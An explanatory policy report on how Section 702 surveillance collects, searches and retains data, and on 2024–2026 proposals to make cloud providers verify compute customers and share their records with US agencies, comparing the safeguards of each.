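# Lessons from Section 702 surveillance for sharing cloud computing customers' data with security agencies

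## How Section 702 surveillance works and what its rules require

Some proposals for overseeing artificial intelligence would have cloud companies identify the customers who rent large amounts of computing power and pass those customers' records to intelligence agencies. It is hard to judge from the proposals alone who would search the records, for what purpose, and for how long. But the United States has eighteen years of documented experience with a comparable flow of data from surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

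Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008 to let US agencies collect the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad from US companies without a warrant for each person. A compute customer register, meaning a collection of cloud customers' records that an agency would hold or could search, would probably work much the same way. Private firms hold the data for their own business reasons, the government orders them to hand it over, the agencies store it, and written rules govern what they do with it. Much of what went wrong under Section 702 is public because the government has declassified court opinions and published audits and yearly statistics.

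Section 702 resembles a register only in part. It allows agencies to collect the contents of messages, which a register would not. But analysts pick Section 702 targets one at a time, while a register would include every customer above some threshold, suspicious or not.

### From the yearly certification to the company's servers

FISA dates from 1978. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes its ordinary procedure, in which an agency that wants to monitor someone applies to a judge. The agency must show probable cause that the person is a foreign power or the agent of one and uses the account in question. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush instead ordered surveillance under a classified authorisation. Congress later authorised the practice by statute, first with a temporary act in 2007 and then with Section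 702. Under Section 702, a judge approves the rules for the whole programme but does not rule on individual targets.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) gives the fullest recent account of the steps. The board is a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Its staff wrote the report, and the board, which lacked a quorum, did not vote on it. The report favours the programme, so its evaluative language calls for some caution, but it describes in detail how the programme works and cites the underlying procedures.

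Each year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, sign certifications that set out what kinds of foreign intelligence the agencies may seek. The four subjects are foreign governments and related entities, counterterrorism, weapons proliferation and, since 2025, international drug trafficking, a purpose Congress added in 2024. They send the certifications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) along with three sets of rules. Targeting procedures determine whose communications the agencies may collect. Querying procedures determine how staff may search what the agencies already hold. Minimization procedures limit how long the agencies may keep information about Americans and with whom they may share it.

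The Chief Justice designates eleven federal district judges to serve on the FISC, which meets in secret. A judge checks that the package contains everything the statute requires, that gathering foreign intelligence is "a significant purpose" of the programme (it need not be the only one), and that the rules satisfy the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Since 2024 the court must also hear from at least one outside expert, an amicus curiae, whose arguments the government must answer. The court can send the package back for changes, and the board's staff say it often has. An approval lasts up to a year.

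To choose a target, an analyst then starts from a selector, usually an email address or phone number, and must reasonably conclude that everyone known to use it is a foreigner outside the United States. The analyst must also expect the target to possess, receive or communicate foreign intelligence that falls under one of the certifications. This test is much easier to meet than the ordinary FISA test because the target need not be a spy or a terrorist. A foreign official's well-informed business partner could qualify.

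The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimates that Section 702 surveillance had 349,823 targets in 2025, up about a fifth from 291,824 in 2024. A target in this count can be a person, a group or an organisation.

By their own measure, agencies make few targeting mistakes. Between June 2021 and November 2024, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, complied with its targeting rules at least 99.82% of the time, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) at least 99.96%. These rates are based on the number of errors, such as choosing the wrong account or stopping collection on one too late, relative to the average number of accounts under collection. They exclude searches, and the FBI's searches caused much of the trouble before 2023.

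After the court gives its approval, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send written directives to companies. The law calls these companies "electronic communication service providers", a category that includes telephone, email and cloud firms and that Congress widened in 2024. A company that objects can challenge the directive before the FISC. The government can ask the same court to compel a company that refuses, and the court can hold it in contempt. The law shields companies from liability for complying.

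The data a company hands over depends on what it keeps. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news analysis by the anoni.net community, reports that Apple's transparency report lists photos, email, device backups, subscriber information and connection records among the things a FISA order can require. A company cannot hand over contents that end-to-end encryption puts out of its reach, but it still has the account details and connection records. These are similar to compute customer data, which is what a cloud company knows about a customer (identity, payment, chip type, hours of use) without opening the customer's files.

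### Who holds the data and who may search it

Only the NSA and the FBI collect data under Section 702. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) also get access to raw, or "unminimized", data, which nobody has yet assessed for foreign intelligence value or for whether the rules allow the agency to keep it. The NCTC receives its data from the NSA or the FBI and has its own minimization procedures. Access also varies by certification. In general, only the NSA and the CIA may receive, search and share the raw data collected under the drug certification.

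The FBI may see raw Section 702 data only when it relates to a national security investigation that the bureau has formally opened. In 2025 that covered about 3.02% of all targets, or roughly 10,600, and the share has stayed between 3% and 4% since 2022. But the FBI can also investigate and arrest people inside the United States, so its small share matters more to Americans than the rest does. Congress therefore wrote a set of restrictions that apply only to the FBI.

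When a US person (a citizen, a permanent resident, or a company or association that counts as American) exchanges messages with a targeted foreigner abroad, the agencies obtain both sides of the exchange, but not the rest of the US person's mailbox. This is called incidental collection, although it is an entirely predictable result of the program's design. All three federal appeals courts that have considered the practice found that it needs no warrant and is reasonable under the Fourth Amendment.

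Those rulings concern the collection. The fight in Congress is about what comes next, when an official types an American's name, address or phone number into the stored data. Officials call this a query. Since 2018 Congress has required each agency with raw data to have court-approved querying procedures, and these apply the same standard to message contents and to the surrounding records of who contacted whom. Unless an exception applies, a query must pass three tests:

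- Purpose: the person searching must intend to retrieve foreign intelligence information.
- Justification: the person must have a specific factual basis for believing that the search is reasonably likely to find some.
- Design: the search terms must be tailored so that they do not pull up unnecessary material.

Under this standard, the agency doesn't have to suspect the American of anything, and no judge sees the request. The standard deliberately doesn't require suspicion because many of these searches concern potential victims. For example, an agency that knows foreign hackers are at work may search for a company's name to find out whether they have broken into it.

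The 2024 reauthorization act, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), added more requirements for the FBI. Agents must now opt in to searching Section 702 data, which searches could previously include by default. Before searching for an American, an agent must write down the justification and get a supervisor or attorney to approve it, and the Department of Justice must audit the search within 180 days. These rules followed years of improper searches by the bureau. ODNI reports that the FBI ran 7,413 searches on US persons in 2025, up from 5,518 in 2024, and that the other three agencies together used 7,724 US person search terms.

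Defenders of the present system say that a query collects nothing new, since the agencies are only searching messages they already obtained lawfully. Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff cite a 2023 case in which the FBI disrupted a possibly imminent attack on American infrastructure less than a month after first identifying the suspect, a US person, and searching for that suspect in Section 702 data. Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reply that the government would otherwise need a warrant to read an American's correspondence, and that collecting it from the other end of the conversation should not remove that requirement.

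The disagreement is about whether searching stored messages is a new intrusion or only makes use of an earlier one. A register of cloud customers would raise a milder version of the same issue, since most of its records would be harmless until someone searched them.

### What the agencies may keep, and when they may name names

Each agency has its own minimization procedures, which set the rules for keeping and sharing data. *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency*, dated July 2024 and since partly declassified, shows how such rules work in practice.

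The basic limit on retention is five years from the date the certification expires. The NSA can therefore keep a message collected on the first day of a one-year certification for six years, and one collected on the last day for five. Before that deadline, analysts must destroy information about a US person as soon as they can identify it as clearly irrelevant to the purpose of the collection, or as containing no evidence of a crime that the rules allow them to share. The procedures do not require anyone to search the stored data for Americans' messages, so a message that no analyst opens stays there until the deadline.

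Much also depends on whether the analyst knows that the person is American. When this is unclear, the procedures rely on presumptions. The NSA treats a person known to be in the United States as a US person unless there is reason to think otherwise. It treats a person abroad, or whose location is unknown, as a foreigner. The second presumption applies to many people online, and it would matter for any register of cloud customers because an agency would know many of them only by an account name and a payment card.

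Several exceptions lengthen or loosen the limits:

- The NSA may keep an item past five years if it specifically determines that the item meets its retention standards, for example because it contains foreign intelligence.
- The Department of Justice can order it to preserve data for a lawsuit. Staff who are not working on the case then generally lose access to that data.
- It may keep information for one year to check whether anyone has compromised its own systems.
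- In an immediate threat to human life it may depart from the procedures at once and report afterwards to the Department of Justice, which informs the court.
- The limits do not restrict system maintenance, compliance with court orders, or certain kinds of internal oversight.

Each of these exceptions is defensible on its own. The foreign intelligence exception has the most effect, because it covers exactly the material the agencies wanted in the first place.

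The law bars agencies from identifying a US person in intelligence reports without that person's consent, unless the name is necessary to understand the intelligence or judge its importance. Analysts normally replace the name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person", a practice the agencies call masking. An official who receives the report can get the name by asking for it and showing a need to know.

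In 2025 the NSA unmasked 24,487 identities in response to requests from other agencies, nearly twice the 12,873 of 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure. One disclosure can name a very large number of potential victims, so the total alone doesn't show whether agencies requested identities because of a hacking threat or out of curiosity about political opponents.

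The other large exception is for evidence of crime. The procedures must allow an agency to keep information about an American, and to share it for law enforcement purposes, if it is evidence of a crime that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit, even if the crime has nothing to do with foreign intelligence. In 2024 Congress barred the FBI from running searches solely to find evidence of crime, except in emergencies or to meet its duty to disclose material in litigation. Agencies may still keep and share evidence of crime that they come across in the course of other work.

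### One email, from collection to deletion

In a hypothetical case, an engineer in Ohio, a US citizen, works for a company that makes vacuum pumps. One of her customers is a purchasing manager in another country. NSA analysts believe he buys equipment for a weapons programme, so they have entered his email address as a selector under the proliferation certification. The engineer is not a target and cannot become one under Section 702. No judge has considered either of them by name.

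She emails him a price quotation with technical drawings attached. His mailbox is with a US company that has received a directive, so the company hands over the email and drawings. The NSA stores them with her name and address unmasked, because masking applies to reports, not raw data. The company does not hand over her messages to her family and other customers.

When an analyst opens the email, the analyst first checks whether it is foreign or domestic. It is foreign because one party is abroad. The analyst then confirms that it is to or from the target, since the NSA must destroy messages that merely mention him. Finally, the analyst checks whether it contains foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The analyst would have to destroy the email if it only proposed a date for lunch, but the NSA may keep a price quotation for pumps that a uranium enrichment plant could use.

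Some months later the FBI, which receives the manager's messages because it has an open investigation into his purchasing network, finds the engineer's name on a shipping document. An agent wants to search for her. The purpose is foreign intelligence, the shipping document supplies the specific fact, and the agent limits the search to her work address and the dates of the shipment. A supervisor reads the written justification and approves it. If the agent had searched for her because she had applied for a job at the bureau or quarrelled with a neighbour, the search would have lacked both a foreign intelligence purpose and a specific fact to support it. A search for everyone at her company would probably have lacked a specific fact and been too broad. In the job and neighbour cases, only an honest written justification and an attentive supervisor could prevent the search, since the audit happens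 afterwards.

The agencies' report might state that a US person offered the manager a certain type of pump. Under the NSA's definitions, mentioning a product by its brand name or its manufacturer's name does not count as identifying a US person, so the report can include those names and a knowledgeable reader may guess the company anyway. An export control official who needs to know whom to warn can ask for the engineer's name.

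If the email shows that the engineer knew what the pumps were for and agreed to evade the export rules, it is evidence of a crime, and the agency can pass it to prosecutors. The government has not obtained a warrant at any point. Prosecutors who want to use such material in court must notify the defendant. ODNI reports that in 2025 the government gave notice in six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain kinds of FISA information. If nobody prosecutes the engineer, she will very likely never learn that any of this happened.

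How long the email is kept depends on which of these paths it took. If nobody opened it, it is deleted five years after the certification expires. If an analyst judged it to be foreign intelligence, it can be kept longer. If the engineer had sent it while travelling, from a personal address that nobody could place, the NSA would have presumed that she was a foreigner, and her protections as an American would have begun only when someone noticed the mistake.

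### The lapse of June 2026 and the fight over renewal

Section 702 technically expired on 12 June 2026. Congress has always given it an end date, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time for only two years. It then extended the April 2026 deadline to June. Cappelletti, Jalonick and Tucker (2026), in *Republican senators warn surveillance program may lapse after Trump intel pick backlash*, report that Senate leaders of both parties were nearing agreement on a long-term extension when President Donald Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance regulator, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Seven Republicans then joined nearly all Democrats in blocking the bill. The director is one of the two officials who sign the certifications and orders to companies described above, so the senators were voting in part on who would sign them.

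Collection has nevertheless continued. Under the 2008 act, any order, authorisation or directive in force when the law ends stays in effect until it expires. According to lawmakers and congressional aides, the court had approved another year of surveillance in March 2026, in a ruling the government has not published. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

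Some commentators wondered whether companies would now refuse to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service points out that the court can still enforce existing directives and that the companies are still protected from liability. The court set a precedent in 2008, when it ruled that it could compel a company to obey a directive issued under the temporary 2007 act even though the act had expired.

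The administration wants the law restored, and the two officials who sign the certifications and the head of the CIA asked Congress to do so in a November letter. Supporters can point to how widely agencies use the information. In 2025, 63% of the articles in the President's daily intelligence briefing contained Section 702 information from the NSA, and in the second half of the 2025 fiscal year, 89% of the FBI's raw technical reporting on emerging and disruptive technologies relied on Section 702. These figures come from agencies with an interest in renewal, and they measure how often the information appears, not how much readers would have missed without it. Still, a source that appears in so much of the briefing is probably useful.

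A House bill before Congress would extend Section 702 unchanged. A Senate bill would instead require a warrant before officials search the collected data for information about Americans, and would narrow the range of companies that must cooperate.

The timing of Section 702's renewal has become as contentious as its content, because Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and the new Congress will probably want more restrictions. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has described a plan to attach renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants to act before the new Congress arrives, arguing that it would produce "a very different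 702".

Some Democrats disagree with Himes. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Senator Ron Wyden opposes any renewal this year without major reforms and has never felt so close to getting them. EFF and more than 25 other groups wrote to Congress on 12 November to oppose adding the extension to the defence bill. Guariglia (2026) makes the same objection for EFF in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*.

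As of 18 November, House and Senate negotiators were still working on the defence bill and had not settled whether it would include Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still treated the question as open on 4 December. It also points out something that tends to be missing from the American debate, which is that the warrant reformers want would cover only searches for Americans. A foreign customer of a US company would therefore gain nothing from it.

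If Congress does nothing by 17 March 2027, the agencies will have to use the ordinary FISA procedure, which requires an individual application and a finding of probable cause for each target. Many current targets would not meet that test, because expecting someone to have useful information does not show that they work for a foreign power. It is also hard to imagine eleven judges, all of whom also sit on ordinary federal courts, handling anything close to 349,823 applications a year. In June, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the intelligence and judiciary committees, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies list the targets they stood to lose and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

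## Proposals to give intelligence agencies the records of cloud computing customers

Section 702 already lets the government collect data from cloud companies, but only after an analyst has picked out a foreigner's account. Since 2021, officials and members of Congress have proposed that cloud companies check who their customers are and that the government learn about some of them without picking them out first. Some proposals would have the company keep a file until an investigator asks for it, and one would require the company to notify the intelligence agencies directly.

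### What a provider knows without opening a file

A compute provider rents out processing power. The largest American ones are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. For AI work, they mainly rent out specialised chips, sometimes thousands at a time. The compute customer data a provider holds includes billing details such as chip type and hours of use, the amount of data moved in and out, and the internet addresses people signed in from.

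Cloud providers don't normally look at a customer's code, training data or finished model. Customers install their own software on the rented machines, contracts limit when the provider's staff may look inside, and many customers encrypt their files with keys they hold themselves. Part of this protection depends on the provider keeping its promises, since it runs the machines and could often see more than it does. The provider routinely sees more on "managed" services, where it runs some of the software for the customer.

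But the billing records alone support some strong inferences. Suppose a customer rents 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, which is about 35 million chip hours. Each chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic used for training, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the most the customer could have done is

16,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that peak, or about 5 × 10^25 operations. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, which falls between the two figures. An official who saw only the customer's bill would know that the customer was probably building a very large model, but not whether the model crossed the threshold.

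Network traffic helps show what a customer used the chips for. Training an AI model keeps all of them busy day and night and moves a great deal of data among them, but little in or out of the building. Chips running a chatbot are busiest when its users are awake, and they constantly exchange data with the outside world. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues (2024) argue that cloud providers can estimate both the type of work and the amount of computing it used from information they largely already have.

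The same records can reveal information the customer wants to keep private. A drug company that has never rented more than a few chips and suddenly rents 2,000 has started a project its competitors don't know about. A laboratory's rentals show the scale of its work months before it announces a model, and a sharp fall might reveal that it is short of money. Payment details may identify a defence ministry that buys through a contractor. Sign-in records show where engineers work and when they travel. A foreign government would reasonably regard a list of its ministries that rent American chips as intelligence about itself, even if nobody had opened the ministries' files.

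### Why security officials want the records

The main argument for these proposals is that cloud computing can undermine export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but a customer who cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one. Nover's *Enter the cloud wars* recounts that when the Biden administration proposed customer checks, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Reuters that "those chips are in American cloud data centers". The House Select Committee on China makes the same argument in *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), warning that China can train its models on hardware it could not legally import.

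Shenzhen University is an often-cited example of a Chinese organisation renting chips that were barred from sale to China. In August 2024 Reuters reported, from Chinese tender documents, that the university had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account to use Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services in this way. Renting the chips was generally legal, because the export rules covered shipping a chip but not using it remotely.

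The example shows that the route was open, but not that anyone had trained a leading model that way. At the prices of the time, $28,000 bought a few thousand chip hours, compared with 35 million in the calculation above. The university also bought the service through a Chinese intermediary, so Amazon's records might have named the intermediary and not the university. Identity checks would therefore have to cover resellers to be of much use.

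Hacking is a separate argument for sharing customer records. The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* describes how Chinese and Russian hackers rent servers in the United States to attack from, which gives them an American internet address and lets them blend in. The NSA is not allowed to monitor American networks. A hacker abroad is a lawful target under Section 702, but an analyst needs an email address or phone number to start from, and someone has to notice the account first. Customer records contain those details, so a register of compute customers might be used to find new Section 702 targets as well as to check chip rentals.

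### From bank customers to compute customers

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking, where the law requires banks to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim applied the idea to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They were concerned about more than China and wanted the government to have warning of sudden or dangerous advances in AI. They also noted that a provider can cut off rented access at any time, whereas a chip cannot be taken back once it has been shipped.

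Under the scheme, government and industry would agree on a threshold of computing power high enough to cover only frontier AI development, and would adjust it as the technology changed. Providers would verify customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones. The government would need staff who understood the technology, and other countries would have to adopt similar rules, or customers could move to providers there.

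Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) why computing power is convenient to regulate. Large clusters are easy to detect, suppliers can deny access to them, their capacity can be measured, and few companies make the chips. They also warn that badly scoped rules could damage privacy and concentrate power. So it matters whether a proposal includes a threshold, and most proposals in Washington do not.

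### The Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, mainly to combat hacking. President Biden's order of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreigners who train large AI models. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), published on 29 January, combined the two requirements.

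It covered "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run software of their own. Free trials counted too. Each provider would have to write a customer identification programme, and before opening an account for a foreign customer it would have to collect:

- the person's or company's name and address, and the places from which the service would be used
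- for a company, the country whose law governs it and the names of its beneficial owners, meaning individuals with substantial control or at least 25% ownership
- the means of payment, down to the card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and phone number
- the internet addresses used to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each visit.

A bank would ask for most of this. The last item, however, keeps growing for as long as the customer uses the account and becomes a log of the customer's movements.

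The rule exempted an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, a term that here included anyone located in the United States. Providers would still have to ask every customer to find out who was exempt. The rule would cover an Ohio software firm that was 30% owned by an investor in Germany, but not a Chinese student renting chips from a dormitory in Ohio.

Providers would have to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. This is a minimum, whereas the five-year period in the NSA's Section 702 rules is a maximum with exceptions. But the records would stay with the provider, which would have to protect them from staff who had no need to see them. The programme would also have to cover how the provider would tell customers about disclosures of their identifying information, and include some form of redress for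 customers whose identity the provider could not verify. Section 702 has no comparable provisions for the people whose messages are collected under it.

Investigators would have to ask the provider for a customer's file, but providers would report some AI training without being asked. According to the National Law Review, providers and their foreign resellers would report known cases of foreign persons training large models that could help with malicious cyber activity, such as denial-of-service attacks. "Known" had its export-law meaning, which includes being aware of a high probability. The reports would go to the Commerce Department, normally within 15 days, and would include the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations and the expected dates of the training run.

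The department would have used "interpretive rules" to define which models counted. It could revise these much more easily than the regulation, so it could have widened the reporting duty without new public comment. The reports would have gone to Commerce rather than the intelligence agencies, but the department works with those agencies on export controls and would probably have shared at least some of them.

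The rule apparently never became final. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), written on the day comments closed, 29 April 2024, reported that the department intended to finish by the end of the year, but it did not. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports but left the 2021 order standing. A public database of AI policy still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. In January 2026 a member of Congress drafted a bill that would require the same department to write such rules, which would have made little sense if it already had.

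### The draft bill of January 2026, clause by clause

That member was Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat. His U.S. House draft, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), is date-stamped 11 January and is barely five pages long.

The first clause requires the Secretary of Commerce to make providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. If "an entity associated with a specified foreign entity" is using the service, providers must give "such a verification" to the intelligence community and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

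Almost every term in that sentence is broader than it appears. The draft takes "specified foreign entity" from the tax code, where Congress added it in 2025 to deny clean energy tax credits to businesses tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The definition covers firms on several government blacklists, companies based in those four countries and companies they control. It also covers the countries' citizens, unless they are also American citizens or permanent residents. The draft could therefore cover the Chinese student in Ohio, whom the 2024 rule left out. Because it does not define "associated", it might also cover an American start-up with a Chinese shareholder or research partner.

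The draft also does not define "verification". It could mean a one-line notice that a company is a customer, or the customer's whole file, including passport scans and card numbers. The "intelligence community" is a legal term for 18 organisations, including the CIA, the NSA and parts of the FBI. By comparison, only four agencies may receive raw Section 702 data.

The draft's title and heading are about training AI models, and it defines "AI", but no clause that imposes a duty mentions AI or sets a threshold for computing power. A provider would therefore have to report a Chinese bakery that rented a small server for its website on the same terms as a laboratory with 16,000 chips.

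Under the second clause, Commerce must then work with the intelligence agencies and CISA to determine whether a customer "from" a specified foreign entity is using the service for malicious cyber activity. If so, the Secretary must ban the customer from the service. The draft does not require the government to notify the customer or hear its side, and it does not define malicious cyber activity.

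The remaining provisions would give Commerce 180 days to issue regulations. The department would report to Congress after a year, and then annually for five years, on how customers use cloud services, what percentage of customers are specified foreign entities, and how many of those entities have "malicious intent". To calculate that percentage, it would need at least some figures on all customers. Commerce and CISA would also study a system for screening out malicious foreign customers in advance.

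What the draft leaves out is easier to see next to the Section 702 rules:

| | Section 702 | The January 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the data | Court-approved tests of purpose, justification and design | No rule |
| Retention | Usually five years from the end of the yearly certification, with exceptions | No limit |
| Onward sharing | Court-approved limits, with Americans' names normally masked | No limit |
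| Outside check | Yearly court review and an oversight board, as well as audits by the Department of Justice | No outside auditor, only Commerce's own reports to Congress |
| Appeal | Companies can challenge an order in court, but the people affected rarely learn of it | No procedure for companies or customers |

Short bills often leave the details to regulations, and the Commerce Department could write a retention period or an appeal process into its rules. But those rules would apply to cloud companies, and the department probably could not tell the CIA or the NSA how to search records they already had. General guidelines under a 1981 executive order would still restrict what the agencies did with information about Americans, but most of the people in these records would be foreigners. If Congress wants limits on the agencies that receive the data, it probably has to put them in the statute.

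The draft leaves its number blank. The bill Gottheimer formally introduced later in the year was quite different, for reasons related to a 1986 law.

### Why companies cannot simply volunteer the records

The Stored Communications Act of 1986, at 18 U.S.C. 2702, bars a company that offers the public "remote computing" from knowingly giving a customer's records to any government body in the United States, unless an exception applies. The act defines remote computing as storage or processing over a communications network, which fits chip rental fairly well.

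The exceptions are fairly narrow. A company may hand over records if the customer consents, if doing so is necessary to protect its own rights or property, or if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Otherwise the government has to compel disclosure, for example with a subpoena for basic subscriber details or a court order for more. The act does let companies give customer records, though not the contents of files, to private parties, so a cloud company can share a customer's records more freely with a marketing firm than with the Commerce Department.

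A cloud provider might notice an odd customer, such as a new trading company in Singapore that rents thousands of chips and connects only from Shenzhen. The provider takes a legal risk by reporting the customer to the government. It could refuse the business instead, but the customer could then try another provider. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, in *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), gives this legal risk as the reason for new legislation.

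John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, cosponsored the resulting *Cloud Security Act* (2026), H.R. 9546. The two men announced it on 26 June, and the official record dates its introduction and referral to the House Judiciary Committee to 30 June. The bill would let providers voluntarily report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by customers linked to American adversaries. Unlike the January proposal, it would not create a standing duty to notify the intelligence community.

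People have nevertheless confused the two texts. In his statement on the June bill, Moolenaar said it would require companies to verify their users' identities, as the January draft would have, while Gottheimer's office described voluntary reports. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* also described the June bill in the January draft's terms.

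The official record of the Cloud Security Act lists both subsection (b) and subsection (c) of the 1986 provision among the laws the bill refers to. Subsection (b) contains the exceptions for the contents of communications, and subsection (c) contains the exceptions for customer records. The press release also uses the phrase "customer content or records". The bill would therefore probably let a provider hand over some of what a customer stored, as well as billing records and sign-in logs. That would be a much larger disclosure than records alone, and closer to what Section 702 collects.

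A voluntary system also has weaknesses that a compulsory one avoids. No judge or official has to approve a report, and each company decides what looks suspicious. A company with large government contracts may feel it has little choice but to volunteer. But a company that can decline to report is under less pressure to report everyone. Banks face penalties for missing a suspicious transaction, and American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

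### Export licences, the White House accord and the AI task force

The Remote Access Security Act would regulate the rental of chips without setting up reporting to intelligence agencies. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, explains that the bill would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to remote access, including access through the cloud. A provider would then need a licence to rent a controlled chip to a customer who could not legally import it. According to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), companies would have to do more to verify customers and document transactions. Exporters generally have to keep such documents for five years and produce them if the Commerce Department asks.

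The Remote Access Security Act has advanced further than any of the bills on reporting. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Lobby, a bill-tracking site, shows that the Senate then sent it to the Banking Committee and has not yet passed it. FDD Action was still endorsing it as a bill on 25 June.

The sponsors of the Senate version, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (U.S. Senate, 2025), include both Ron Wyden and Tom Cotton, who are on opposite sides of the fight over Section 702. They can agree on this bill probably because it regulates who may rent a chip but doesn't address who in the government may see information about the rentals.

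Two newer initiatives come from the White House, and neither clearly adds any sharing of customer data. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. It commits the companies to internal controls on their most capable models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Mascellino does not mention customer records, and of the three big cloud companies only Google signed.

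On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", which according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has told AI laboratories to report incidents. An incident report mainly describes what a model did, but if a customer's account was involved, the laboratory would naturally name the customer. The report would then go to a body led by one of the two officials who sign the Section 702 certifications. It is unclear whether the task force expects such details.

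### Objections from business and privacy groups

The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, argued that the 2024 rule exceeded the powers of the Commerce Department and of the executive orders behind it. This is a serious objection because the rule rested on a president's emergency powers. Congress could resolve it simply by passing a law, such as one of the 2026 bills.

The group also objected that the rule covered ordinary users, since it applied to nearly any rented computing, including free trials. The usual reply is to set a threshold, as Egan and Heim proposed, so that only the largest customers have to identify themselves. This works for AI training but not for hacking, because a hacker needs only one cheap server, and a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary users would exempt hackers too. The 2024 rule and Gottheimer's draft both used one set of checks for the two purposes,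 so both had to cover almost everybody. Two separate schemes would make more sense, with a register for very large rentals and much lighter requirements for the rest.

Cloud companies opposed the 2024 rule while it was being prepared. The obvious worries for business are the cost of checking customers and the risk that foreign customers will move to providers in other countries. That risk is real for small accounts, because a company that needs an ordinary web server can find one almost anywhere. It is smaller for large AI clusters, which few providers can supply and which depend on chips that the United States already controls.

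Critics also complain that determined adversaries will lie. They can use shell companies, borrowed identities or resellers, as the Shenzhen purchase suggests, while honest customers bear the burden of the checks. Supporters can answer that the 2024 rule covered foreign resellers and beneficial owners, and that 35 million chip hours are difficult to disguise. Someone could still split a large job among many accounts and providers, although training one model across scattered clusters is slower and harder. The checks would probably catch some large users, deter others, and miss most small ones.

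Privacy critics object that a central collection of these records would expose business secrets and personal details to anyone who could search or steal it. Defenders reply that companies already hold the records and investigators can get them with a subpoena. That is true, but a subpoena names a particular customer and leaves a trace outside the agency that sent it. An agency with its own copy could search for any customer at any time, and outsiders would find out only if the agency's logs were accurate and someone checked them. Foreign customers, who would make up most of the collection, would also have fewer rights under American law than the Americans in it.

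The 2024 rule mostly avoided this problem by leaving identity records with the provider until someone asked for a particular one. But this approach is slow when an investigator knows that a suspicious company is renting chips but not from whom, because the investigator would have to ask every provider in turn. The delay may be acceptable in export control cases, which tend to take months, but less so during an attack already under way.

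## The FBI's improper searches of Section 702 data, 2016 to 2025

The FBI's searches of Section 702 data are the best documented example of what can go wrong when an agency can search its own copy of records. Between 2016 and 2021, FBI staff ran tens of thousands of improper searches, including some for protesters, murder victims and political donors. Compliance has since improved a great deal, but it is less clear how much of the improvement will last.

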